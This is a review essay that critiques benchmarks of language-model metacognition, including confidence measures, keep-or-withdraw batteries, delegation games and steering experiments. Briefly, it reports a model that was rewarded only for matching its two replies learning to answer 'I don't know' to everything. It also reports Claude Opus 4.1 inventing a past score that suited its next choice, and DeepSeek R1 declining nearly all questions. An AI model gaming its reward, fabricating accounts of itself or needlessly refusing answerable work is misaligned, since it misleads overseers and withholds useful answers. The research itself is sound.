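*H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, in bits. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. Without its confidence, the uncertainty about whether each answer is right is 0.88 bits. The model expresses high confidence in 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and low confidence in 40, of which 16 are right. Knowing the confidence lowers the average uncertainty to 0.67 bits. Dividing the reduction of 0.21 bits by the original 0.88 gives a normalised meta-I of 0.24. A score of 0 means that confidence is uninformative, and 1 means that it always reveals whether the answer is right.

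This measure does not assume bell curves and works for any number of possible answers. Cacioli calls it a measure of efficiency, but it is closer to a measure of sensitivity, because it adjusts for how uncertain correctness was at the start but not for how much evidence the model had. With confidence split into high and low, the two ideal observers would score about 0.04 and 0.13.

### What meta-I showed

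Cacioli tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters (adjustable internal values): Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and two versions of Llama-3-8B. The models answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from a similar set, Natural Questions, at seven settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Cacioli measured confidence by the average log-probability the models assigned to the tokens (pieces of text) in their answers, rather than by asking them how confident they were. This measures how readily a model produces an answer and may have little to do with any judgment about it.

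On TriviaQA, the base version of Llama-3, which was not trained to follow instructions, had the most informative confidence, with a normalised meta-I of 0.30. It was also the least accurate, at 48 percent. Gemma had the least informative confidence (0.15) and the highest accuracy (63 percent). On Natural Questions, accuracy and meta-I had no rank correlation. All four models had their lowest meta-I on science and technology questions, and Gemma's ranged from 0.08 on those to 0.28 on popular culture. Raising the temperature lowered every model's accuracy but barely changed meta-I for three of them.

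Cacioli also calculated how much accuracy would improve if each model gave only the more confident half of its answers. Accuracy rose 26 points for Llama-3's base version, from 48 to 74 percent, and 17 points for Gemma. Ranking the models by gain produced the same order as ranking them by meta-I, a rank correlation of 1.00. An earlier version of the paper reported 0.80.

Meta-I and the gain from abstaining would rank four models in the same order by chance one time in 24. Both are computed from the same answers and confidence values, so we should expect some agreement. Type 2 AUROC also ranked the models in that order. The result confirms that abstaining is more useful when confidence is more informative, but it gives no reason to prefer meta-I to AUROC.

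The change from 0.80 to 1.00 followed a correction to how Cacioli had graded the answers. His program often rejected right answers that appeared inside longer sentences. People who checked a sample found that it had missed 53 percent of one model's right answers but only 26 percent of another's. After the correction, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points and its meta-I on TriviaQA fell from 0.33 to 0.21, moving it from first place to third. The paper's earlier finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence no longer held. About 18 percent of the answers the program rejects are still right. Grading mistakes matter more here than on an accuracy test because they can make well-placed confidence look like a failure of monitoring.

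### The choice of scale

Models asked for their confidence as a number also tend to reuse a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. For each model, three numbers made up 78 to 92 percent of the ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68 percent of the questions, but got only 79 percent of those right.

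The researchers then changed the confidence scale and added a seventh model for part of the comparison. All seven models had a higher ratio of meta-d′ to d′ on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.71 to 0.79 for Llama-3-8B. In tests with two of the models, the advantage was the same at higher temperatures. A 60–100 scale was worse for all six models tested on it, and GPT-5.2's ratio fell to 0.69.

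The models' habits with numbers explain part of this. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, multiples of five made up 58 to 68 percent of the ratings, though they are only 7 of the 36 permitted values. One model, Qwen3-30B, gave a number well outside the range on 21 percent of questions. Changing the top of the scale from 100 to 97 slightly lowered the ratio for every model.

The exact ratios are doubtful, however. Dai and Wang compute d′ from confidence in right and wrong answers, the method Cacioli rejects, and their meta-d′ is in effect a type 2 d′. They also count confidence as high when it is above a fixed fraction of the scale, such as 90 percent. A model that always said "95" would count as highly confident on a scale from 0 to 100 but not on one from 60 to 100, where 95 is only 87.5 percent of the way up. Some of the difference between scales may therefore come from the cutoff. The clustering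 of ratings doesn't depend on these choices, and it is reason enough to distrust comparisons between models that used different scales.

### What trained confidence tracks

These measures all use the confidence a model expresses but don't show what that confidence is based on. The experiment described earlier, in which models learned to predict their own accuracy, addresses this. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer gave ten open-weight models multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to estimate the probability that it would choose the right option. The researchers read each estimate from a probe, a small added component that converts the model's hidden states into a number. They tested the models on topics kept out of the training, such as ophthalmology.

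The confidence the models stated in words before training had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04), while the probe's estimates after training had a correlation of 0.73. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the method of getting an answer also changed. The trained models could also no longer answer questions, so each one was predicting the accuracy of its earlier, untrained version.

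The researchers then compared the estimates with output consistency, which they calculated from the probability a model gave each option. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 97 percent and each of the others 1 percent, its consistency is 0.88 on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (one option certain). The consistency is the same whether the favoured option is right or wrong, but the model's chance of answering correctly is 97 percent if that option is right and 1 percent if it is wrong.

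On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence estimates correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It gave high confidence estimates on questions it reliably got right, but also on many it reliably got wrong. On arithmetic the pattern reversed, with correlations of 0.84 for consistency and 0.99 for accuracy. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas the medical test questions came from different specialties than those used in training.

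Testing every model on every set of questions supported this explanation. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. On individual questions, too, the models' estimates were closer to consistency than to accuracy when the question was further in meaning from the training data. The models learned to track consistency early in training and their accuracy on particular questions only later.

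The probe may have merely copied the answer probabilities, since it sat at the end of the network, where the model is about to produce them. To test this, the researchers repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. The estimates became less accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.55. They tracked consistency as well as before but largely stopped tracking accuracy on arithmetic.

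These were small models answering without written reasoning, and larger ones may have better signals. But Yax and colleagues suggest that any model might fail to detect the errors it is most confident in, because if it learned a falsehood as thoroughly as a fact, it may have the same internal signal for both.

### Does fine-tuning teach anything more?

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* at first seems more hopeful. The researchers used the same two questions as before, one asking for an answer and one asking whether the model knew it. They made many slightly altered copies of a model by adding random noise to its parameters, scored each copy, and moved the model towards the copies that did best. A copy earned one point for a right answer, and one point for saying "yes" with a right answer or "no" with a wrong one. The point for right answers was necessary because, when the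 researchers rewarded only the match between the two replies, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every question and to say that it didn't know.

Training raised type 2 d′ from 0.20 to 0.93 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 0.29 to 1.02 for the 3B version. The 3B model's accuracy also rose from 36 to 51 percent, so some of its gain in type 2 d′ may reflect better performance at the task. Better performance cannot explain the 1.5B model's gain, because its accuracy fell by a percentage point.

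Training for calibration had much less effect. For the 1.5B model, a standard method cut ECE from 80 to 8 percent but raised type 2 d′ only to 0.43. A method that trains models to decline questions beyond their knowledge did well on its own measure but lowered type 2 d′ from 0.44 to −0.24. A negative value means the model was more likely to say it knew the answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

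The models had trained only on English TriviaQA questions, but type 2 d′ also rose on three other sets of factual questions, and in Chinese, Korean and Spanish for the one model tested in those languages. The researchers argue that such models refer to their internal states and do more than recognise familiar kinds of question.

Their strongest evidence comes from a test on invented facts. They trained the 1.5B model on half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then trained its self-assessment on TriviaQA as before. Its type 2 d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Since the events were made up, the model could not have learned in its original training which questions it would get right. But its accuracy of about 51 percent suggests that the test included both halves of the set. If so, a model could score well on type 2 d′ by recognising the questions it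 had been trained on.

The results also fit the findings of Yax and colleagues. A model that had learned to say "yes" when it strongly favoured one answer would improve on new datasets, in other languages and on newly learned facts, because it could use its consistency as a signal on any question. More direct evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning brought the model's stated confidence closer to its separately measured uncertainty between answer options. Intervening on the model's internal states also changed its stated confidence while leaving its accuracy largely intact. This resembles the selective disruption that Singh and colleagues wanted to see, although it doesn't show that the model represents the uncertainty as its own.

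To test whether training teaches more than consistency, researchers could look only at questions that a model answers the same way nearly every time. If the model's confidence still separated its right answers from its wrong ones, it would have to be using information other than consistency. The test should use topics far from the training data, so that the model could not rely on what it had learned about the kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

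## Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Confidence ratings show how sure a model says it is of its answers, but not whether it would withdraw the doubtful ones. In spring 2026 several researchers built benchmarks that test how models judge their own answers, and one of these has models decide whether to keep or withdraw an answer. Google DeepMind partly prompted this work by listing the abilities it wanted benchmarks for and offering prizes for building them.

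### DeepMind's taxonomy and contest

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning. It defines one of them, metacognition, as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. This knowledge includes what the system can do, what it knows and how it tends to behave. Monitoring includes estimating whether an answer is right, noticing errors and telling where a piece of information came from. Control includes correcting errors and choosing how to study.

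The definition adds self-knowledge to Nelson and Narens's monitoring and control. Burnell and colleagues concede that this knowledge might just be a special case of knowledge about the world. For example, a model could learn its own limits from a published evaluation, as it learns other facts. Burnell and colleagues also define each faculty by what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so, so a good score would not show whether a model represents its own states.

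They propose testing each faculty with unpublished questions and comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for some areas, including metacognition.

DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle launched a $200,000 contest on 17 March 2026 to fill the gaps (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*). It had tracks for metacognition, learning, attention, executive functions (such as planning) and social cognition. Each track offered two prizes of $10,000, with another $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall. Entrants had a month to submit their work.

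nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one of the grand prizes went to Eros GenAI for GAUGE, a benchmark of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The article is mostly about another winner, which users of the programmers' forum Hacker News dismissed as "blatant AI slop". It quotes nothing from that entry, so it is evidence that people disputed the judging, not that any particular benchmark is flawed.

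zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* argues that a decision might reveal more than a confidence rating, because a stated number may mean nothing to the model, and even a well-calibrated one may have no influence on what the model does next. Economists have a similar worry about surveys, and prefer to infer what people want from what they buy. A researcher could likewise offer a model bets and calculate the confidence that its choices imply, but the calculation works only if the model is rational, indifferent to risk and trying to maximise its expected winnings. zxsimon got stuck on metacognition and won a prize in the hackathon's executive functions track instead.

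### The withdraw delta

Cacioli's *Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* tests such decisions on a larger scale, with 524 questions in six tasks. Twenty models current in spring 2026 answered each question once. In five of the tasks, the models learn invented words, judge claims true or false, work out what speakers mean and believe, interpret ambiguous passages, and compare quantities. One question is whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger. After each answer, the model must choose KEEP or WITHDRAW, and then BET or NO_BET on being right. The procedure comes from a 1996 study by Koriat and Goldsmith, in which people answered questions and then decided which answers to volunteer.

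Cacioli's main measure is the withdraw delta, the difference between how often a model withdraws its wrong answers and how often it withdraws its right ones:

$$\Delta_{\text{withdraw}} = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{right})$$

The two models from the beginning each got 80 questions right and 20 wrong. Suppose each withdraws 25 answers. The model that picks at random withdraws 5 of its 20 wrong answers and 20 of its 80 right ones. Both rates are 25 percent, so its delta is 0. The other withdraws 18 wrong answers and 7 right ones, for a delta of 90 − 9 = 81 percentage points. A model that keeps everything has a delta of 0, and so does one that withdraws everything.

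The delta depends on how readily a model withdraws answers as well as on how well it detects errors. Suppose a model's doubt follows a bell curve for right answers and the same curve, shifted up by one standard deviation, for wrong ones. If the model withdraws an answer whenever its doubt passes the midpoint between the curves, it takes back 69 percent of its wrong answers and 31 percent of its right ones, for a delta of 38 points. A second model detects errors equally well but withdraws only when its doubt is 1.5 standard deviations above that midpoint. It takes back 16 percent of its wrong answers and 2 percent of its right ones, so its delta is only 14 points. Type 2 d′, which corrects for the difference in threshold, is 1 for both.

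### Three profiles

Cacioli sorts the models into three profiles. A model shows blanket confidence if it keeps at least 95 percent of its answers, blanket withdrawal if it keeps at most 10 percent, and selective sensitivity if its delta is at least 15 points. The table gives the average delta over the five tasks for seven of the models. The ranks run from 1 to 19 because Cacioli left out DeepSeek R1.

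| Model | Mean withdraw delta (points) | Delta rank | Accuracy rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +39.4 | 1 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +31.6 | 2 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | +27.9 | 5 | 7 |
| GLM-5 | +14.6 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +5.1 | 17 | 18 |
| Qwen 80B Think | +1.5 | 18 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.0 | 19 | 6 |

Eight models showed selective sensitivity, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen 80B Think and all four Gemini models in the study showed blanket confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97.1 percent of its answers and was very slightly more likely to withdraw a right answer than a wrong one. Cacioli describes this profile as consistent with monitoring without control, but models that could not detect their own errors would behave the same way.

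DeepSeek R1 was the only model to show blanket withdrawal. It withdrew 91 to 99 percent of its answers on each of the five tasks, although it scored 100 percent on four of them. Its withdraw delta cannot be calculated for those four because it gave no wrong answers. Cacioli suggests that R1's long reasoning raises enough doubts to make it withdraw answers by default. DeepSeek V3.2, which does not reason at such length, kept 97.8 percent of its answers on the true-or-false task. But Qwen 80B Think also reasons at length and kept nearly all of its answers.

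The remaining six models fit none of the profiles on average. GLM-5 missed selective sensitivity by 0.4 points. The definitions can also overlap. A model that got 98 of 100 questions right and withdrew only its two errors would have a perfect delta of 100, but it would also count as blanketly confident because it would keep 98 percent of its answers. The reluctant model in the earlier example would count as blanketly confident too if it were right 90 percent of the time, since it would keep 96 percent of its answers.

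Moving the cut-offs by five percentage points changes the profile of 9 or 10 of the 20 models, although Cacioli says the cut-offs sit on a "stability plateau". The profiles are therefore better read as descriptions of a few extreme cases than as types of model.

### Small numbers of errors

Strong models make few mistakes, so there are few wrong answers to calculate a delta from. Sonnet's highest delta was 93.0 points, on comparing quantities, where it got 86 of 88 questions right. These figures are possible only if it withdrew both of its wrong answers and 6 of its right ones. If it had kept one of the wrong answers, its delta would have been 43 points. Its average over the five tasks would have fallen by 10 points, dropping it from first place to fourth.

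GLM-5's results have the same problem. It got only 5 of the 116 social questions wrong, and its delta of 59.1 on that task corresponds to withdrawing 3 of those 5 answers and 1 of the 111 it got right. Its delta on the true-or-false task was 0, and Cacioli cites GLM-5 as an example of how much self-monitoring varies between subject areas.

Each model answered each question only once, so nobody knows how much these figures would change on a second run. Models' scores are only moderately consistent across the six tasks (Cronbach's alpha is 0.54). Cacioli interprets this as a sign that self-monitoring is partly domain-specific, as it is in people. But noise from small numbers of errors would also make the scores less consistent, and only repeated runs can distinguish between these explanations.

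The same caution applies to his results on model size. On the true-or-false task, the delta fell as model size increased in the Qwen family, from 30.1 to 21.8 to 11.2 points, but rose in the GPT-5.4 family, from 17.1 to 22.4 to 27.7. Averaged over all five tasks, however, the largest Qwen model had the highest delta of the three, so the decline may be specific to the true-or-false task.

Accuracy and delta are roughly unrelated across the models as a whole, with a reported correlation of +0.16, although Cacioli also describes the two rankings as "largely inverted". Some models do rank very differently on the two measures, such as Haiku, which is 13th for accuracy and 2nd for delta. But even among the 12 models whose ranks he prints, the rank correlation is only about −0.19, whereas a complete inversion would be −1. He also cites his study of four smaller models, which found the same inversion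 by another method, but that finding disappeared when he corrected the grading.

A lack of correlation means that a buyer who chose a model for its accuracy would learn almost nothing about whether it withdraws its wrong answers.

The contrast between Sonnet and the Gemini models is better supported than the exact ranks, because the pattern of keeping nearly every answer on five tasks appears across hundreds of decisions. *Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry in the contest's metacognition track, asked seven models 100 questions in three separate runs. It also ranked Sonnet first, with a score of 0.58, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sixth, with 0.38.

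### Errors that nobody withdrew

Six questions in the word-learning task were designed to mislead. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, and they kept and bet on all of those answers. This would be expected from Yax and colleagues' findings, since a model that reliably makes the same error can't detect it by looking for inconsistency in its answers.

Another possible explanation is that the answer key is debatable. In a sample question from the same task, a "fep" is star-shaped, yellow and bumpy. The model must decide whether a star-shaped, orange, fuzzy object or a circular, yellow, bumpy one is more likely to be another fep. The question describes only one example of each kind of object, so it doesn't establish whether shape matters more than colour and texture. If the misleading questions are similar, some of the models' confidence may have been reasonable. The withdraw delta is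 calculated as if the key were correct, and with so few errors per model, a handful of disputed questions can change it a lot.

The decision to withdraw is also a verbal report. The model writes KEEP instead of "90 percent", and neither keeping nor withdrawing the answer affects its score on the task. Because the scoring doesn't favor any particular confidence threshold, the one a model uses may reflect how its developers trained it to sound. The bets don't solve this problem because they have no stakes either. zxsimon's method of calculating confidence from bets requires a known payoff. So do tests like Ackerman's Delegate Game, in which the choice counts.

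### Asking for help in advance

The battery's sixth task does have payoffs. Cacioli added it as an exploratory extension for the contest, after registering his plans for the other five. The model chooses one of three options before answering each of 72 questions. It can answer directly and get full credit if it is right, ask for a hint and get half credit, or decline and get a quarter. This tests whether a model can anticipate its errors rather than recognise them afterwards.

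Cacioli found a correlation of only 0.17 between the withdraw delta and how often a model answered directly. With 20 models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.29 to +0.57, so he relies more on individual cases. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 withdrew wrong answers selectively but answered 98.6 percent of the questions directly, and he concludes that they monitor without regulating. Haiku asked for hints on 13.9 percent of the questions, and he considers it the only top model that both monitors and regulates.

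A simpler explanation for Sonnet's behavior may be that the payoffs favored answering directly. Since a hint earns at most half credit, answering directly is the best choice whenever a model has a better than even chance of being right. Sonnet's score of 0.91 implies that it got about 65 of its 71 direct answers right. If it had foreseen all six errors and answered each of those questions correctly after a hint, it would have gained only 3 points out of 72. Answering almost everything directly was therefore close to the best possible strategy, and is weak evidence of whether Sonnet can anticipate its errors.

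The correlation also compares two different kinds of quantity. The withdraw delta measures how well a model separates its errors from its right answers, while the rate of direct answers measures how readily it answers without help. Two models could be equally good at predicting their errors but differ greatly in how readily they answer, so we should expect a weak correlation even if a single process produced both judgments. Similarly, Haiku's requests for hints are evidence of regulation only if it made them on the questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

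A fairer comparison would use a delta for both. Researchers would record which questions a model requested help with, then make it answer every question without help, as the monkeys had to in the forced tests. The share of wrong answers on which the model had requested help, minus the same share for right answers, would measure foresight in the same units as the withdraw delta.

The task does reveal some clear failures. DeepSeek R1 declined all but one of the questions and scored 0.253, barely above the 0.25 that a model would get by always declining. The small model Gemma 1B scored 0.115, so it would have more than doubled its score by declining every question.

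### A second battery, with human participants

Confidence ratings may show whether a model that is confident in nearly all its answers has any signal of its errors. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) offers some evidence, because its eight models include Gemini 2.5 Flash, which kept nearly all its answers in Cacioli's battery. Oliveira's battery has 78 questions in five tasks, but only two of the tasks compare the model's confidence with its own results. In two others, the model looks for mistakes in someone else's reasoning and its confidence isn't involved. The fifth is mostly about what kinds of question are answerable.

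In one of these, the models answered 24 questions with a number, such as how many stations the New York subway has, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Flash did best of the eight, with a rank correlation of 0.55 between confidence and correctness, although with so few questions the confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.80. In the other task, the models answered 12 factual questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Flash gave 100 on eleven of them and 95 on the twelfth, which it got right. Sending answers with confidence below 80 to a human reviewer would have caught none of Flash's errors.

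Flash seems to have some information about its errors that it doesn't always express, which supports Cacioli's description of the Gemini models as monitoring without control. The support is limited because the two studies used different questions. A direct test would collect both a confidence rating and a decision to keep or withdraw the answer on the same items.

Oliveira's main result is a 47-point gap between Flash's scores on the two tasks, 88 and 41, but the size of the gap means little. The 88 is a rescaled correlation, on which a model with uninformative confidence would score about 50. The 41 is based on a Brier score, minus a penalty of up to 30 points for varying confidence too little, with thresholds Oliveira set after seeing the data. His program also marked two of Flash's right answers wrong because of how Flash wrote the names, for example "Lord Ismay" instead of "Hastings Ismay".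 Counting them as right would raise the 41 to about 58 and shrink the gap to 30 points. The finding that Flash's confidence was nearly constant doesn't depend on these scoring choices, since Flash gave 100 even on the two questions it actually got wrong.

DeepSeek R1 withdrew almost every answer in Cacioli's battery. But it gave the same confidence on all 12 factual questions, and that confidence must have been high to produce its score. Its withdrawals may therefore reflect how it responds to the word WITHDRAW more than any doubt about its answers.

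Oliveira also tested 69 people on 30 of the questions. He had predicted that education and score would have a correlation of at least +0.30, as they might if the battery measured an ability that develops with learning. The correlation was −0.071, with a confidence interval from −0.24 to +0.10. He accepted that the prediction had failed and gave up the claim that the battery measures a stage of development.

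The test was fairly weak because 97 percent of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, which left little variation in education to correlate with anything. Most worked or had trained in science and technology, and 88 percent used AI every day. The battery also fell short of the reliability standard Oliveira had set, which was 90 percent agreement between participants and a Krippendorff's alpha (agreement corrected for chance) of at least 0.25. The task with 12 factual questions reached an alpha of 0.66 but only 83 percent agreement, and the other four tasks missed both targets.

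Oliveira attributes the low agreement to unclear scoring rules. But he calculated agreement from whether each person got each question right, so it would also be low if people knew different things. He plans to repeat the study with at least 100 people from more varied backgrounds. Cacioli has not yet tested any people on his battery, so neither study can place a model on the human scale that DeepMind proposed.

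## Acting on one's own uncertainty

In most of Cacioli's battery, keeping or withdrawing an answer has no effect on a model's score, so the choice may be only another verbal report. Animal researchers could not question their subjects, so they had to give the choice consequences. In an opt-out test, such as the one Hampton gave monkeys, an animal can decline a hard trial in return for a small but certain reward. Declining is the better choice only if the animal would probably have failed, so choosing well requires some information about its own chances of success.

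*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* adapts the idea because Ackerman considers language models' reports about themselves especially unreliable. Developers train models on much of what people have written, including descriptions of people's own thoughts, and reward plausible and pleasing replies. A model can therefore use learned text to produce a convincing account of its uncertainty, whether or not the account matches what is happening inside it. When Ackerman let Claude Opus 4.1 explain its choices in one of his games, it once wrote that it had got 11 of 50 earlier questions right, and at other times 32. Nobody had told it its score, and the invented figure tended to fit the choice it was about to make.

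### The Delegate Game

A model first takes a baseline test. It later sees 50 other questions, its own unmarked answers to them, and whether a teammate got each one right, but not the teammate's answers. In the game that follows, the model either answers each question or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of getting as many right answers as possible for the team. The teammate is fictional, so the researcher sets its accuracy. If the teammate is right 60 percent of the time, the model should pass the question to the teammate whenever its own chance of being right is below 60 percent.

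Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on questions from SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. He also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, for a total of four sets.

Ackerman's main measure is the partial correlation between getting a question right at baseline and choosing to answer it in the game. For example, if a model got half the questions right at baseline, then chose to answer 65 percent of those and 35 percent of the rest, the correlation would be 0.3. The correlation is "partial" because it leaves out whatever a set of control variables can account for. It needs these controls because a model might just pass on questions that look hard. Ackerman controlled for topic, type of answer, human difficulty ratings, question length and the share of characters that are not letters. Where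 he had token probabilities, he also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right, and controlled for its estimate.

Many models scored significantly above zero, but few did so on all four sets, and the highest correlation was 0.3. More recent models generally did better.

A correlation of 0.3 is stronger than it seems, because the measure also depends on how good the model's information is. Among the models with token probabilities, the AUROC of baseline confidence was between 0.5 and 0.75. For example, a model might get half the questions right and have an AUROC of 0.75. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, even if it used its confidence perfectly, it would answer about 68 percent of the questions it had got right and 32 percent of those it had got wrong, for a correlation of only 0.37.

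Ackerman therefore also replaced correctness with the entropy of the model's baseline answer, which is low whenever the model strongly favours one option, right or wrong. This second measure tests whether the model acts on its confidence even when that confidence is misplaced, so choosing to answer a question on which it was confidently wrong counts in the model's favour, whereas it counted against the model on the first measure. The correlation between entropy and the model's choice was nearly 0.5 for the best model. A model computes its token probabilities only at the last step and cannot use them while deciding, so Ackerman infers that an earlier internal signal influences both the probabilities and the choice.

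### What else moves the score

Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate that had answered all 50 questions correctly. Ackerman suspects that developers trained this reluctance into them, and that it explains GPT-5's poor result. Such reluctance can lower the score of a model with excellent self-monitoring. If a model would get half the questions wrong and delegates only 5 percent of all questions, its correlation is just 0.23, even if it would have got every delegated question wrong. Grok 3 had the opposite bias and delegated questions to a teammate that had answered only 5 of 50 correctly.

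Surface features of a question also affect whether a model delegates it, often as much as the model's own uncertainty or more. These features can mislead the model. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, an interim report on the game, reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept delegating questions whose answer was a person, although it did about as well on those as on others. In the later study, nearly 30 percent of the question features that significantly predicted delegation appeared on questions the models were more likely to get right.

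The team's results reflect these problems. A model that used all its information well would help the team score higher than either member could alone. Only Sonnet 3.5's team did so, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases the team did substantially worse than its better member would have alone.

The Delegate Game does seem to work better than asking models how confident they are. When Ackerman had the models rate their confidence instead, the ratings usually followed surface cues more closely than the delegation choices did, and followed baseline entropy less closely. Surface cues also had more influence in a simpler game with no teammate, where the model could either pass or answer and risk losing a point. In a stricter version of the Delegate Game, the model had to decide whether to delegate before it could give an answer, so that having an answer ready would not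 keep it from delegating. The correlations with entropy were weaker but mostly remained. Ackerman still can't rule out that the models learned during training which kinds of question they tend to get wrong, as an outsider could learn from their test results.

### The Second Chance Game

A model can know that it has an answer without knowing which answer it will give, much as people can have a word on the tip of their tongue. Ackerman's second game tests whether a model knows which answer it will give. Ackerman shows the model a question from the baseline test with its earlier answer blanked out, tells it that the answer was wrong, and asks for a different one. To comply reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said. Ackerman gives the models no practice at this, whereas some researchers fine-tune models to predict their own behavior.

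Models sometimes change an answer just because the prompt has changed. Ackerman therefore runs a neutral version in which the earlier response "was lost in transmission" and the model simply chooses again. The score is the extra change in the real game, divided by the most extra change that was possible:

$$\text{normalised lift} = \frac{\text{change rate in the game} - \text{neutral change rate}}{1 - \text{neutral change rate}}$$

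If a model changes 20 percent of its answers in the neutral version and 50 percent in the game, its lift is the 30-point increase divided by the largest possible increase, 80 points, or 0.375. A model that always changed its answer in the game would score 1, and one that changed its answers equally often in both versions would score 0. Many models had a positive lift, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

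A model could also raise its change rate without any idea of what it had said before. Ackerman tested three such strategies on the two multiple-choice sets, using 12 models whose answer probabilities he could measure:

- A model that guessed at random would do no better than chance on the questions it originally got wrong. Every model with a lift did better than that.
- A model that deliberately picked implausible options would rarely choose its second favourite from the baseline test. Most models chose it more often than chance, but Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode and a few others did not.
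- A model that made its choice noisier would have higher entropy in the game than at baseline. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 did, among others.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had a lift on both sets that none of the three strategies could explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with thinking turned off, had one only on GPQA. Since the three models that succeeded on both sets all came from OpenAI, Ackerman suggests that the company's training methods may have helped.

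The models were more likely to change answers they were unsure of. This doesn't fit the idea that they recall what they would say, because a person doing that should find it easiest to avoid answers they are sure of. The result could arise if the word "incorrect" merely made a model's most likely answer somewhat less likely, so that a close second could overtake it. The model would still have to compute its most likely answer, but it need not represent that answer as its own earlier one. Researchers could check this by telling the model that somebody else's hidden answer was wrong. If it moved away from its most likely answer just as often, the game would be measuring how models respond to criticism of a likely answer.

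### Does confidence drive the choice?

Ackerman's evidence for an internal signal is correlational. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to change the signal directly. They first gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA and recorded its confidence, measured as the probability it gave its chosen option. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The recorded confidence affected abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty, the meaning of the question, or how easily a search would find relevant text.

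GPT-4o did not choose very well which questions to decline. It declined 57 percent of them, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 64 to 69 percent. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, so under the same bell-curve assumptions, it could have reached roughly 94 percent accuracy by answering just the 43 percent of questions it was most confident about. The prompt may partly explain this, because it falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option.

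For the causal test, Kumaran and colleagues added a pattern of activity to the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B. Pushing towards high confidence cut abstention to 7 percent, and pushing the other way raised it to 66.5 percent. But they built the pattern by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which it barely did, so the pattern may have acted partly on the preference for abstaining. Their finding that 67 percent of the effect passed through confidence has the same weakness, since they measured confidence by how much the real options rose relative to the abstain option. Because the model picks whichever option is most probable, this measure of confidence is close to a measure of the decision itself.

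In a separate step, the models rated their confidence in the answers they had given. In all four models tested, these ratings helped to predict abstention even after accounting for the answer probabilities, although they were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The choice to abstain therefore seems to depend on more than how strongly a model favours one option. It may also depend on self-evaluation, or just on an impression that the question looks hard. Ackerman measured that impression, but this study did not.

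### Taking the decision away from the model

If models have some information about their errors but use it poorly, someone else could use it for them. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested this with 16 models, mostly open-weight ones from 2024 and 2025. It first measured each model's accuracy in eight subjects, such as arithmetic and social reasoning, and called a subject weak if the model scored below its own median there. The models then worked on tasks that each combined two subjects, and for each part they could answer it themselves, use a tool or hand it over. The confident failure rate is the share of weak-subject parts that a model answered itself and got wrong.

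| Condition | Confident failure rate | Parts the model answered itself | Accuracy on those parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.600 | 90% | 36% |
| Model sees its own scores by subject | 0.605 | 85% | 37% |
| Scores plus an instruction to act on them | 0.514 | 77% | 38% |
| A program hands over weak subjects | 0.143 | 46% | 46% |

The last two columns cover 11 of the models, and the accuracies follow from the reported totals. Showing models their own scores did not change the failure rate, while outside control cut it by 76 percent. Wang concludes that models have partial self-knowledge but don't act on it, and that safer systems require "external metacognitive scaffolding" rather than better self-knowledge.

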